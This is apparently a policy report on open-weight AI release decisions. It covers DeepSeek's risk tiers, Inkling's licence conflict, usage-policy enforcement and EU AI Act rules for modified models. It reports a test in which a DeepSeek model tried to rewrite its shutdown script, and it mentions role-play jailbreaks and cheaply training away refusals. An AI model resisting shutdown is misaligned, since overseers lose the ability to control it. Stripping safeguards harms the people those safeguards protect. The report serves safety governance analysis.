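Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was "not likely to add material risk" beyond existing open-weight models. Inkling's general benchmark scores make this plausible. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, Inkling scored 63.8%, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 82.7%, so an attacker who wanted a downloadable model for hacking already had a better one. The company's conclusion about biology is harder to judge because the model card gives no scores for dangerous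 biological ability.

Thinking Machines also considered that a model can add risk by making an existing ability easier to use. A model that accepts photographs might help a novice more than a text-only model with the same knowledge. But even the compressed version of Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of graphics memory, so most people would have to rent it from a hosting company.

In the tests, Inkling sometimes complied with harmful requests that were presented as role-play or worded indirectly. Thinking Machines advises downstream developers to test the model for their own purpose and to add filters, rate limits and monitoring. This advice helps only developers who want a safe product, so Thinking Machines had to base its release decision on the assessment of the model with refusals removed.

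Thinking Machines delayed releasing the weights of its next model. *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026), published on 5 November, announced that the model would be available first through Tinker, where customers could fine-tune it but couldn't download the result. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, after outside safety testing, so it could still change or withdraw the model if the testers found a serious problem.

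### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026, covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but a model it approves for its website and API will need separate approval before anyone can download it, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

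Approval for hosted use isn't enough, because DeepSeek's filters don't come with the weights. Concordia AI had recently tested a DeepSeek model with and without the provider's safeguards. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 40% of the time without them and 12% of the time with them.

Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it must therefore test it with service-level safeguards turned off, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports. This test is weaker than OpenAI's. The model still has its trained-in refusals, so it could appear harmless because it declines to answer. To find the worst case, DeepSeek would also have to train the refusals away and try to improve the model's dangerous skills.

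DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers, separately for each risk area:

| Tier | How the model compares in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, stronger safeguards, tests without filters, and committee approval |
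| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the analysis estimates how close a model comes to it. For L2 models, DeepSeek must favour safeguards that still work after release and consider releasing the model in stages. The committee has at least seven members from management and from teams such as safety, law and product development.

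DeepSeek won't go ahead with a release if the remaining risk is too high. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that the company can pause the release, switch to a different version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability.

The policy leaves much to DeepSeek's judgement. ChinaTechNews notes that the policy relies on experts rather than fixed numerical limits and doesn't promise to publish the full safety-margin analysis for the most capable models. DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be independent of those that manage releases, but both work for the same company. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) questions whether AI companies will keep such voluntary commitments when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

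### One invented model in three tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a new model and scored it from 0 to 100 in each risk area, where a higher score means a more dangerous capability. The numbers are invented, and a real classification would involve more judgement.

| Risk area | New model | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 68 | 60 | 80 | L2 |
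| Chemical and biological | 50 | 55 | 70 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 58 | 62 | 75 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 41 | 45 | 65 | L1 |

The model's average score is 54.25, slightly below the open-weight models' average of 55.5. A policy based on averages would have put it in L1. Under DeepSeek's policy, its high score for cyberattacks means it needs the L2 checks before anyone can download it.

Suppose DeepSeek's experts put the red line for cyberattacks at 75. The model is seven points below it, and the committee might approve releasing the weights after a few weeks in which selected defenders use the model to find and patch flaws. If the model had scored 82, it would be in L3 and above the red line. DeepSeek then couldn't publish the weights, but it could run the model on its own servers if the model passed the separate approval for hosted release.

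Suppose the model scores 68 as before, but a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 70 for cyberattacks while the committee is still deliberating. DeepSeek's model is now below the best open-weight model in every area, so it drops to L1. It no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although its abilities haven't changed.

### The case for comparing with what is already available

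If people can already download a model that scores 70, withholding one that scores 68 does little to protect anyone. An attacker would use the stronger model, while honest users would lose access to the new one, which might be cheaper, work better in their language or run on smaller hardware. Commey's model of substitutes leads to the same conclusion.

However, scores don't measure everything that matters to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that two models with similar scores may differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune, or in how often they hallucinate. Thinking Machines likewise says that finding that a model doesn't advance the most dangerous capabilities is "important but not sufficient."

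The answer also depends on which models the developer compares its own with. Artificial Analysis expected Inkling 2 Small to become the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China once its weights were available (*Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small*, 2026). Comparing it only with American and European models would therefore suggest that it moved the frontier. Including Chinese models gives a different answer, and is more realistic because attackers can download those too.

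### How small steps add up

Each release can also raise the standard against which developers judge the next one. Suppose the best open-weight model scores *b* in some dangerous area, every new release adds δ (delta) points, and everyone agrees that a model scoring *H* would be too dangerous to publish. After *n* releases the best score is

*b* + *n* · δ,

and it reaches *H* once *n* is at least (*H* − *b*)/δ. If *b* is 60, δ is 3 and *H* is 80, the seventh release takes the score to 81. All seven developers could truthfully report that their model added only three points.

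DeepSeek's tiers limit this effect but don't remove it. An L1 model can't raise the standard, because it is by definition weaker than the best open-weight model. L2 models can raise it, and they need a red-line analysis. But if another company publishes a model above the red line, weaker models that are also above the line fall into L1, where the tier rules don't require that analysis. The L3 boundary also moves when the best closed model improves. An open-weight candidate that scores 82 is in L3 when the best closed model scores 80, but in L2 after a closed model reaches 90.

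Open-weight models have improved quickly since OpenAI's study. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break into the simulated networks without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks. A developer who uses the best open-weight model as the standard in late 2026 is therefore accepting a much higher level of capability than OpenAI did in 2025. Marginal-risk assessments can't fairly be blamed for the improvement, since developers have many other reasons to train better models.

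The same speed makes each assessment go out of date sooner. Inkling 2 Small scored 31 on Artificial Analysis' index of general ability, 18 points more than Inkling-Small, released in July. The index doesn't measure dangerous skills, but a gain that large means Thinking Machines couldn't rely on its July assessment for the November model.

An assessment can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. The weights of gpt-oss are the same as in 2025, but people can now connect them to better agents or use much stronger models to prepare training data. OpenAI measured the worst that a skilled team could do with the methods it had then. If someone finds a better method in 2027, OpenAI's result may no longer describe the worst case.

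### What the developers say in reply

Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could gradually reach dangerous levels without any single large jump, so they say developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did this by testing whether gpt-oss could reach High. Wallace and colleagues also predict that even small open-weight models may eventually reach that level. Continuing to release models safely would then require new ways to prevent harmful retraining and a society better prepared for biological and cyber threats.

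Thinking Machines' response is to widen access in stages, moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. A model too risky to publish today may become acceptable after defenders have patched their systems. The company says the stages need not end with open weights. It plans to publish a more detailed framework, but hasn't yet said what evidence would justify the next stage or make it stop. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether the company is following the evidence or just delaying each release.

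DeepSeek has committed to tracking accumulated risk. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) lists what the company will record for each type of harm: its severity, its likelihood, the uncertainty, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. DeepSeek also argues that open weights help defenders. The cumulative record could reveal the problem in the seven-release example, but only if DeepSeek counts other companies' releases as well as its own.

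These replies are convincing for a model well below any agreed danger level, where the marginal comparison is a good reason not to deprive honest users of the weights. Near the danger level, it is a poor reason to publish because the developer is relying on an uncertain test to justify an irreversible step. A fixed limit would then be more useful than a comparison with rivals, and more credible if somebody outside the company checked the result.

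A fixed limit wouldn't stop a rival from publishing first. A developer that withholds its model may lose users to that rival without making anyone much safer, so each company has a reason to wait for the others to adopt the same limit.

### Testing a tool with the models it will meet

If users can replace a tool's model, the developer should likewise estimate the worst case by testing the tool with the strongest model a user could plug in, as Happe and colleagues advise for penetration-testing agents.

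The firm that sells the hypothetical laboratory assistant could test it with the best hosted model it supports, the best open-weight model, and a published copy of an open-weight model that someone has retrained not to refuse requests. The last test costs little because the firm doesn't have to do the retraining itself. The firm should also turn off the permission prompt, as a user might. Harmless stand-in tasks would be enough for most of this testing, and OpenAI mainly used them in its biology tests.

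The firm also needs to know how much of the danger comes from its own product. It can run the same model in a general-purpose agent such as OpenClaw and subtract that success rate from the rate with its laboratory assistant. Suppose last year's best model completed 5% of the risky test tasks in the general agent and 8% in the assistant, so the assistant added three percentage points. If this year's model completes 30% in the general agent and 55% in the assistant, the assistant now adds 25 points, even though the firm hasn't changed its code. The difference could also shrink if the new model is good enough to do the tasks without a specialised tool.

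The firm can't predict which of these will happen, so it should repeat the test whenever a clearly stronger model appears. A small firm can't match OpenAI's spending, but it could keep a fixed set of a few dozen tasks that takes a day or two to rerun.

If the test result is bad, the firm has more options than the developer of an open-weight model would. If the assistant connects to models through the firm's server, the firm can remove the new model from the menu for every customer at once. If customers run the whole tool themselves, the firm can add limits to the next version or start keeping the riskiest functions on its own servers, but customers who have the old version can still connect it to the new model.

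## Inkling's usage terms: licences that follow the weights

A developer can't switch off a model that customers run on their own machines, but may still have an agreement with them. A licence lets people use, change and share a model, and a usage policy lists what they may not do with it. In July 2026 Thinking Machines Lab published Inkling's weights with an open-source licence and a long usage policy, but it is doubtful whether both can apply to the same weights.

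### What the usage policy requires

Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* applies to anyone who accesses, downloads or uses the weights. It prohibits many uses, from making mass-casualty weapons to phishing, spam and unlicensed medical advice. It also covers any modified version, so if the firm that sells the hypothetical laboratory assistant fine-tunes Inkling on its own protocols, the same rules apply to the retrained model.

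Under the policy, the firm would also be responsible for anyone who uses the model through its product. If customers run the software in their own laboratories, that includes conduct the firm can't see.

Thinking Machines allows some fine-tuning that weakens refusals, because its policy forbids people to disable or remove protections only when they do so for another prohibited purpose. An incident responder could presumably train Inkling to stop refusing requests about attack logs, but a fraudster couldn't train it to write phishing emails. This distinction is sensible but hard to enforce, because the two retrained models might look much alike. The policy's rule on hacking is less careful. It bans creating "malicious code" with no exception for authorised work, so a penetration tester who writes an exploit for a client may be breaking it.

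Thinking Machines can change the policy at any time, and anyone who keeps using the model accepts the new version. The laboratory firm could therefore accept new terms just by leaving its product running. Thinking Machines promises to make reasonable efforts to announce important changes, such as posting a notice or sending an email, but it may have no email address for someone who downloaded the weights from another site.

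The policy gives Thinking Machines no right to inspect a user's system, disable a copy or demand that the user delete it.

### The conflict with Apache 2.0

Thinking Machines lists Inkling's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets people use, modify and share a work for any purpose as long as they keep certain notices. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this licence leaves no legal room for a usage policy, because it grants broad rights without requiring users to accept anything and already lists every condition for passing the work on. One of the paper's examples is Alibaba's Qwen, which mostly combines an Apache licence with a separate usage policy. If Thinking Machines accused someone of breaking Inkling's policy, that person could likewise reply that the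 Apache licence permitted the use.

Users noticed the problem within days. One wrote on Hugging Face that the policy covered the weights and any fine-tuned versions, which left the Apache label "obviously out of sync". The user suggested that Thinking Machines either add a notice about the extra terms or drop the label.

Another user, xlr8harder, published a copy of the weights without the policy. In the description of this *Inkling* copy, xlr8harder promises no restrictions beyond Apache 2.0 and notes that Thinking Machines' own repository had neither a licence file nor a notice file at the time. The copy had only 25 downloads in a month, but it was easy to make because Hugging Face lets users duplicate a repository on its servers.

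Thinking Machines' best reply is that the policy is a separate contract, which people accept when they download the weights from its page. xlr8harder allows for this, noting that the copy doesn't affect any agreement someone has made directly with the company. But a person who has only used the copy has made no such agreement. The policy is also easy to miss in NVIDIA's *thinkingmachines inkling* (2026), which puts use of the model under NVIDIA's own agreement, mentions Apache 2.0 as additional information, and lists the usage policy only among the references.

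Thinking Machines could remove the conflict by writing the policy into the licence. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with a usage policy attached. But the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, doesn't accept licences that restrict what people use a work for, so the company would have to give up the "open source" label, which developers know and trust.

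### Tinker before and after a download

Thinking Machines has much more control over customers of Tinker, its hosted fine-tuning service. Its *Service Terms of Use*, last revised in January 2026, six months before Inkling's release, allow the company to review customers' activity and uploads, automatically or by hand, but don't require it to. The company can suspend a customer immediately for a security risk or a breach of its rules, and can end the agreement for any reason with written notice. Departing customers normally have 30 days to export their work, but the company doesn't promise this to anyone it removes for a breach.

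Unlike OpenAI's fine-tuning customers, Tinker customers can download the trained weights of many open models and run them elsewhere. The company's rights to monitor and suspend apply to the service, so the company can't use them to see or stop what a customer does with a downloaded copy.

Thinking Machines still knows whose account trained the model and how that customer paid. It also has a clearer contract with that customer than with someone who got Inkling from Hugging Face, especially if the customer clicked to accept the terms. Under those terms, disputes go to private arbitration in San Francisco, and the customer must cover the company's losses from claims over a model they trained. If a downloaded model turned up in a fraud case, the company would at least have a named customer to pursue. But if that customer had given the file to somebody else, that person would not have agreed to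 any terms.

The January terms barred downloads of the company's own models unless the company agreed otherwise in writing. Terms like these let the company keep Inkling 2 Small on its servers at first.

### Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek

Other developers have put use restrictions in the licence itself. Meta does this with Llama, and Google did it with Gemma until April 2026, when it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0.

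| Model | Licence for the weights | Use restrictions | What someone who shares the model must pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | Apache 2.0 | In a separate policy | Apache's notices; the policy has no explicit duty to pass it on |
| Llama | Meta's community licence | Built into the licence | The licence terms |
| Gemma before version 4 | Google's own terms | Built into the terms | A copy of the terms, a notice, and the restrictions as an enforceable clause |
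| Gemma 4 | Apache 2.0 | None in the licence | Apache's notices |
| DeepSeek's earlier models | DeepSeek's own licence | Attached to the licence | The use restrictions |
| DeepSeek R1 | MIT | None | The copyright and licence notice |

Google's older *Gemma Terms of Use* are the strictest of these on paper. They cover fine-tuned versions of Gemma and models trained to imitate it. If a user breaks the terms, Google can end the agreement, and the user must then delete every copy. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" when it reasonably believes someone is breaking the terms. It could do this on its own servers, or perhaps by asking another host to cut a customer off, but the clause gives it no technical means of stopping a copy on somebody's laptop.

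Google dropped these terms to make Gemma easier to adopt. *Gemma 4* (2026) explains that developers need clear rights and shouldn't have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and published over 100,000 variants, far more than any company could check for compliance. The old terms still apply to the older models.

Google kept its restrictions for people who use Gemma 4 on its servers, where it can close their accounts. When Dawid_M asked about this in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a post on Google's developer forum, the reply was that Google's API terms and list of prohibited uses applied because the user wasn't downloading the weights.

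DeepSeek has also moved towards permissive terms. Its earlier licence listed forbidden uses, but it released R1 in January 2025 under the MIT licence, which has no such list. However, Chae and colleagues point out that the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from R1 also carry the terms of the models it built them on, so a version based on Llama is still subject to Meta's restrictions.

Usage policies were already uncommon before Google's change. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 85% had an explicit licence but only 21% had a usage policy. About 61% had permissive licences, mostly Apache 2.0.

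### Would a court enforce the terms?

A developer could sue over copyright or breach of contract. Copyright would be much more useful, because it applies to everyone who copies the work, while a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

Henderson and Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that American copyright law probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated training process sets the individual numbers. The weights are also functional, more like a method for producing answers than a piece of writing, and copyright doesn't cover methods. If they are right, the usual way of enforcing an open-source licence fails. The owner of ordinary software can withdraw permission to copy it from anyone who breaks the licence, but a model developer may have no such permission to withdraw.

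One counterargument is that copyright protects software even as the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Henderson and Lemley reply that those ones and zeros come from code that a person wrote, whereas nobody writes the weights. A developer could also argue that it selected the training data creatively, but selecting nearly everything on the internet involves little creativity. The software that comes with a model has a better claim to protection, but that wouldn't help Thinking Machines much because people can run Inkling with several independent open-source programs.

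No court has settled the question, so a developer might still win on copyright. If it loses, it has to show that the user agreed to a contract. Chae and colleagues note that American courts are sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, unless the user knew, or had good reason to know, about them. Inkling's download page on Hugging Face has a link marked "Acceptable Use" near the top. The page also provides a few lines of code that fetch the model by name, and someone who copies those lines from a colleague may never open the page.

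Even a valid contract can be unenforceable if it gives a company something like a private copyright over material that copyright law leaves free. Henderson and Lemley think bans on building competing products are especially vulnerable to this objection. Bans on harmful uses are more likely to be enforceable because they protect the public and do more than restrict copying. Thinking Machines would therefore have a stronger case against someone who used Inkling for fraud than against a customer who used Tinker to develop a rival product.

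A court could order a company that broke the terms to stop using the model, but the developer would struggle to prove its own financial loss if the misuse harmed only other people. Suing is also risky for the developer because AI companies collect training data from websites whose terms may forbid it, and a court that strictly enforced a model's terms might enforce those websites' terms too. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of developers that had suspended accounts over such terms, but of none that had sought damages or a court order.

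Chae and colleagues reply that terms can work without lawsuits. Download sites could make users acknowledge the terms before downloading, let other users report violations, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. Requiring a click before download seems well worth doing, because it would help prove that the first user agreed to the terms.

Hugging Face has already used a licence in this way. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the site removed two models relating to China's leader, Xi Jinping, one of them called "XiJinPing Singing". Hugging Face staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence in their public explanation. A site can remove a model within days without settling who owns the weights, though existing copies keep working. But the example also shows that a broad licence term can give a site grounds to remove political satire.

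### How often the terms disappear

Any of these remedies works better if the terms stay attached to the model as people modify it and build it into products, which often doesn't happen.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licences of models on Hugging Face with those of the models they came from. The licence had changed in about 15% of 320,065 pairs, mostly from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. The old Gemma licence most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, although Google's terms required people to pass its restrictions on. A modified model's description was also about half as long as the original's on average, so a link to a usage policy could easily disappear by accident.

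Licence terms are lost far more often when developers build models into applications. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) searched public code on GitHub for several thousand popular models and checked that each program ran the model rather than just mentioning it in a comment. They then compared the licences across 362,424 links between a model and a code repository. By their rules, 35.5% of the links broke the model's terms. Most of these links joined a model under an AI-specific licence, such as Llama's, to an application under a permissive one. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a repository that kept that kind of licence.

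*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), published a year later by the same researchers, found a similar pattern in 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model to an application. AI-specific licences survived 4.2% of the steps from model to application. Permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. For example, the licence for StarCoder, a code-writing model, prohibits certain uses. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder and declared a recognisable licence, 314 had dropped StarCoder's licence.

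These figures count licence labels, so they don't show whether developers broke the model's terms. A developer may put an MIT licence on their own code and still follow every rule in the model's licence. If the program downloads the model from Hugging Face when it first runs, the user can also look up the original terms there. The 35.5% figure also depends heavily on the researchers' rules. A European Commission licensing tool that wasn't designed for AI licences would have flagged only 3.2% of the same links. The 2026 sample covers only models whose developers declare their training data, about 7% of the models on Hugging Face.

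Even so, someone who installs one of these applications often has no reason to suspect that the model has restrictions, so it is hard to argue that they agreed to any. Developers probably cause this more through carelessness than defiance. In the 2025 study, changing the application's licence would have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts between models and applications.

### Cursor and Kimi: how users exposed an uncredited model

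In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning that it was built on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed it to explain, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reported. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base, and that Cursor's own training accounted for the rest.

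Kimi K2.5's modified MIT licence requires a product to display the model's name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or brings in more than $20 million a month, according to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*. Cursor's reported revenue was over $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, more than eight times the revenue threshold. Moonshot employees accused Cursor of violating the licence, then deleted their posts.

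Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor instead. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". That partnership may have had different terms, so it is unclear whether Cursor broke the licence.

Cursor acknowledged Moonshot's model within days, mainly because of publicity. Users had found the evidence, and Cursor had customers and a reputation to protect. The licence helped by giving critics a specific rule to cite. Cursor also depended on a commercial host, which Moonshot could have approached if the dispute had continued.

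Moonshot's rule was unusually easy to check because anyone can see whether a product displays a name. If a company had used Kimi on its own servers to profile people secretly, its customers might not have noticed.

### Who has a reason to comply

Licences work best on identifiable firms with something to lose. The laboratory firm has customers, perhaps investors, and a product it can't easily hide. A hospital that buys the assistant may ask which model it contains and on what terms. A court might never enforce Inkling's policy, but the firm still has good reason to comply, because a public accusation could harm it more than following the rules would.

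Badly written terms therefore harm cautious firms most. Inkling's policy prohibits automated decisions that affect a person's rights in areas like employment and healthcare. A careful company might abandon a legitimate product because of that clause, while a careless competitor goes ahead. The laboratory firm may also dislike building on weights whose usage policy can change after its product ships. It could keep a dated copy of the terms it accepted and ask Thinking Machines for a written agreement, which the policy allows. It could also choose Gemma 4, whose licence has no usage policy that Google can revise later.

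A hobbyist who downloads a copy under a pseudonym has much less to fear. The policy may still persuade hobbyists who want to behave responsibly, if they see it. It won't restrain criminals, who have already accepted the risk of prison and won't worry about breaching a contract.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislators decide which uses of AI to prohibit than leave the decision to each company's terms. They worry that private rules can discourage honest research and protect companies from competition. Legislation is slower to write and has its own enforcement problems, but it can bind people who never saw a licence, including someone who got the weights from a third party.

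## The EU AI Act and US medical-device rules: responsibility after a change

Under the European Union's AI Act, whoever makes a big enough change to an AI product can take on legal duties that would otherwise fall on the original maker. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead authorises a medical device in a particular form and limits how much its maker can change it without applying again.

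### How a user becomes a provider

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company or person that develops an AI system or model and supplies it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer and has fewer duties. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Some of these are stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. Others are part of a product that needs an independent safety assessment, such as many medical devices. Penetration-testing agents and models of DNA don't obviously belong to either group.

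Under Article 25 of the Act, a deployer, a distributor or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on it or substantially modify it. They also become the provider if they give a system that wasn't high-risk a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider didn't plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose.

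If a hospital bought the hypothetical laboratory assistant and used it to diagnose infections in patients, the hospital would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have given the tool a medical purpose, even without changing the model or the code.

The original maker is then no longer the provider of that system, but it may still have to help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, spells out this duty. The maker must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and how the system can fail, and give the new provider access for testing. A maker that breaks these rules can now be fined.

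A maker can avoid the duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Most sellers of general-purpose tools will presumably add this to their terms. The hospital would then have a provider's duties without any right to the maker's documents. The exception doesn't seem to help the maker of a product that is already high-risk.

The amended Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. The exemption for suppliers of free, open-source tools does not extend to suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that builds a diagnostic product on downloaded Inkling weights would therefore need such an agreement in addition to the Apache licence, which does not oblige the supplier to provide that information or access.

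None of this applies yet. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. It entered into force six days before the original date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now start on 2 August 2028. The Commission must also decide by August 2027 where existing product-safety law protects people well enough to replace some of the Act's requirements, possibly including parts of Article 25.

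Most systems already on sale when the rules start will stay exempt until their design changes significantly. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit by that start date, it can keep selling identical ones. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, so the maker has a reason to keep an old model in its product even when a safer one is available.

### The one-third threshold

Different rules apply to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. Under European Commission guidelines (2025), someone who modifies such a model becomes its provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, meaning the large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause. The practical sign of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation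 that went into training the original model.

The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as

*C* ≈ 6 · *P* · *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens the model trains on, counting repeats.

Take an invented open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. The number of parameters is the same before and after fine-tuning, so a modifier would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion further tokens to cross the threshold. Common kinds of fine-tuning use far fewer:

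| What the modifier does | Tokens | Compute in FLOP | Fraction of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains away refusals with 100 examples of 500 tokens, used five times | 250,000 | 1.05 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 20 million |
| Trains on 10,000 laboratory protocols of 1,000 tokens, used three times | 30 million | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ | 1 in 167,000 |
| Trains on as much biology text as O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models | 300 million | 1.26 × 10²⁰ | 1 in 17,000 |

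Qi and colleagues' experiments showed that removing a model's refusals takes few examples, so the fine-tuning job that most increases compliance with harmful requests is also the furthest below the threshold.

The amount of computation is also a poor guide to gains in ability. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these raised benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

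In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission treats the one-third figure as the deciding test and expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the rules. A regulator could still argue that removing the refusals from a very dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk, regardless of how much computation that takes. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

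The Commission has a reasonable case for a high threshold. It wants small companies to be able to adapt models without the paperwork designed for large developers, and it describes the threshold as mainly intended for the future, when modifiers may use much more computation. Cursor may already have exceeded it. If the Kimi base took about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2, as a Cursor executive said, Cursor's modification used three times as much as the base, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would then count as the provider of Composer 2 if it offers the model in the EU.

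A modifier that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A modifier that knows less can therefore face a stricter test. If the original model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the usual threshold is a third of that, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵, but a modifier that can't estimate the original compute must use 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is 20 times lower. Ordinary fine-tuning uses well below either amount.

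A customer who fine-tunes a model through a hosted service may not count as its modifier. Under the guidelines, control of the weights is an important factor in deciding who has modified a model, and with a service like OpenAI's, the provider keeps the weights.

Replacing a model involves no training, so it can't cross the threshold either. When an OpenClaw owner switches from Claude to a local Qwen model, the agent may become much less resistant to attack, but the switch doesn't modify a general-purpose model. Only Article 25 could apply, and only if the resulting system were high-risk.

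Some powerful biology models are outside these rules. The guidelines normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. By the same formula, Evo 2's training took about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over that threshold, but it generates DNA sequences. Someone who trained it to work with human viruses would therefore probably not become the provider of a general-purpose model, however much computation they used.

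### What the original developer still owes

A developer keeps its duties for the model it released, even after others modify it. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits, follow a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A developer outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Anyone else who crosses the one-third threshold has to document only the modification and the new data.

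The duties are heavier for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. It can't avoid this category by citing its safeguards, because the European Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses the underlying risks. This approach suits open-weight models, although their developers can do little about a risk they discover after release.

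Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative, but not from the rules on copyright and training data. The exemptions don't cover models with systemic risk. The hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model could qualify, since training it took less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer would have to publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, and let anyone use, change and share it for free.

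A licence limited to research, or one that requires large companies to get separate permission, doesn't qualify for the exemptions. The Commission accepts narrow safety restrictions if they are proportionate and don't single out particular groups. It also allows reasonable checks on who downloads the model. A developer could verify each downloader's identity and keep the exemptions. But the licence must let those people pass the model on, so the check would only cover the first recipients.

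A model's developer can avoid becoming its provider in the EU by clearly excluding the EU market. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company becomes the model's provider, even if it hasn't changed the weights. A small firm should therefore check the licence for such an exclusion before building on a downloaded model.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models, and require a developer to reduce risks or recall a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Recalling an open-weight model would do little more than stop the developer from offering further downloads in the EU.

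### A ban that depends on safeguards

One of the 2026 amendments deals with missing safeguards more directly than the compute threshold. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems designed to make such material. It also covers other systems if making it is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the provider hasn't taken reasonable measures to prevent it.

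The provider must consider how people might get around its safeguards and respond when it learns that they have. What counts as reasonable depends partly on how it released the system. The European Parliament and Council expect a provider that still controls its system, for instance through a website, to be able to follow up cases of misuse. They accept that an open-source release limits what a provider can correct. A deployer who gets around the safeguards to make such images also breaks the law, however little computation that takes.

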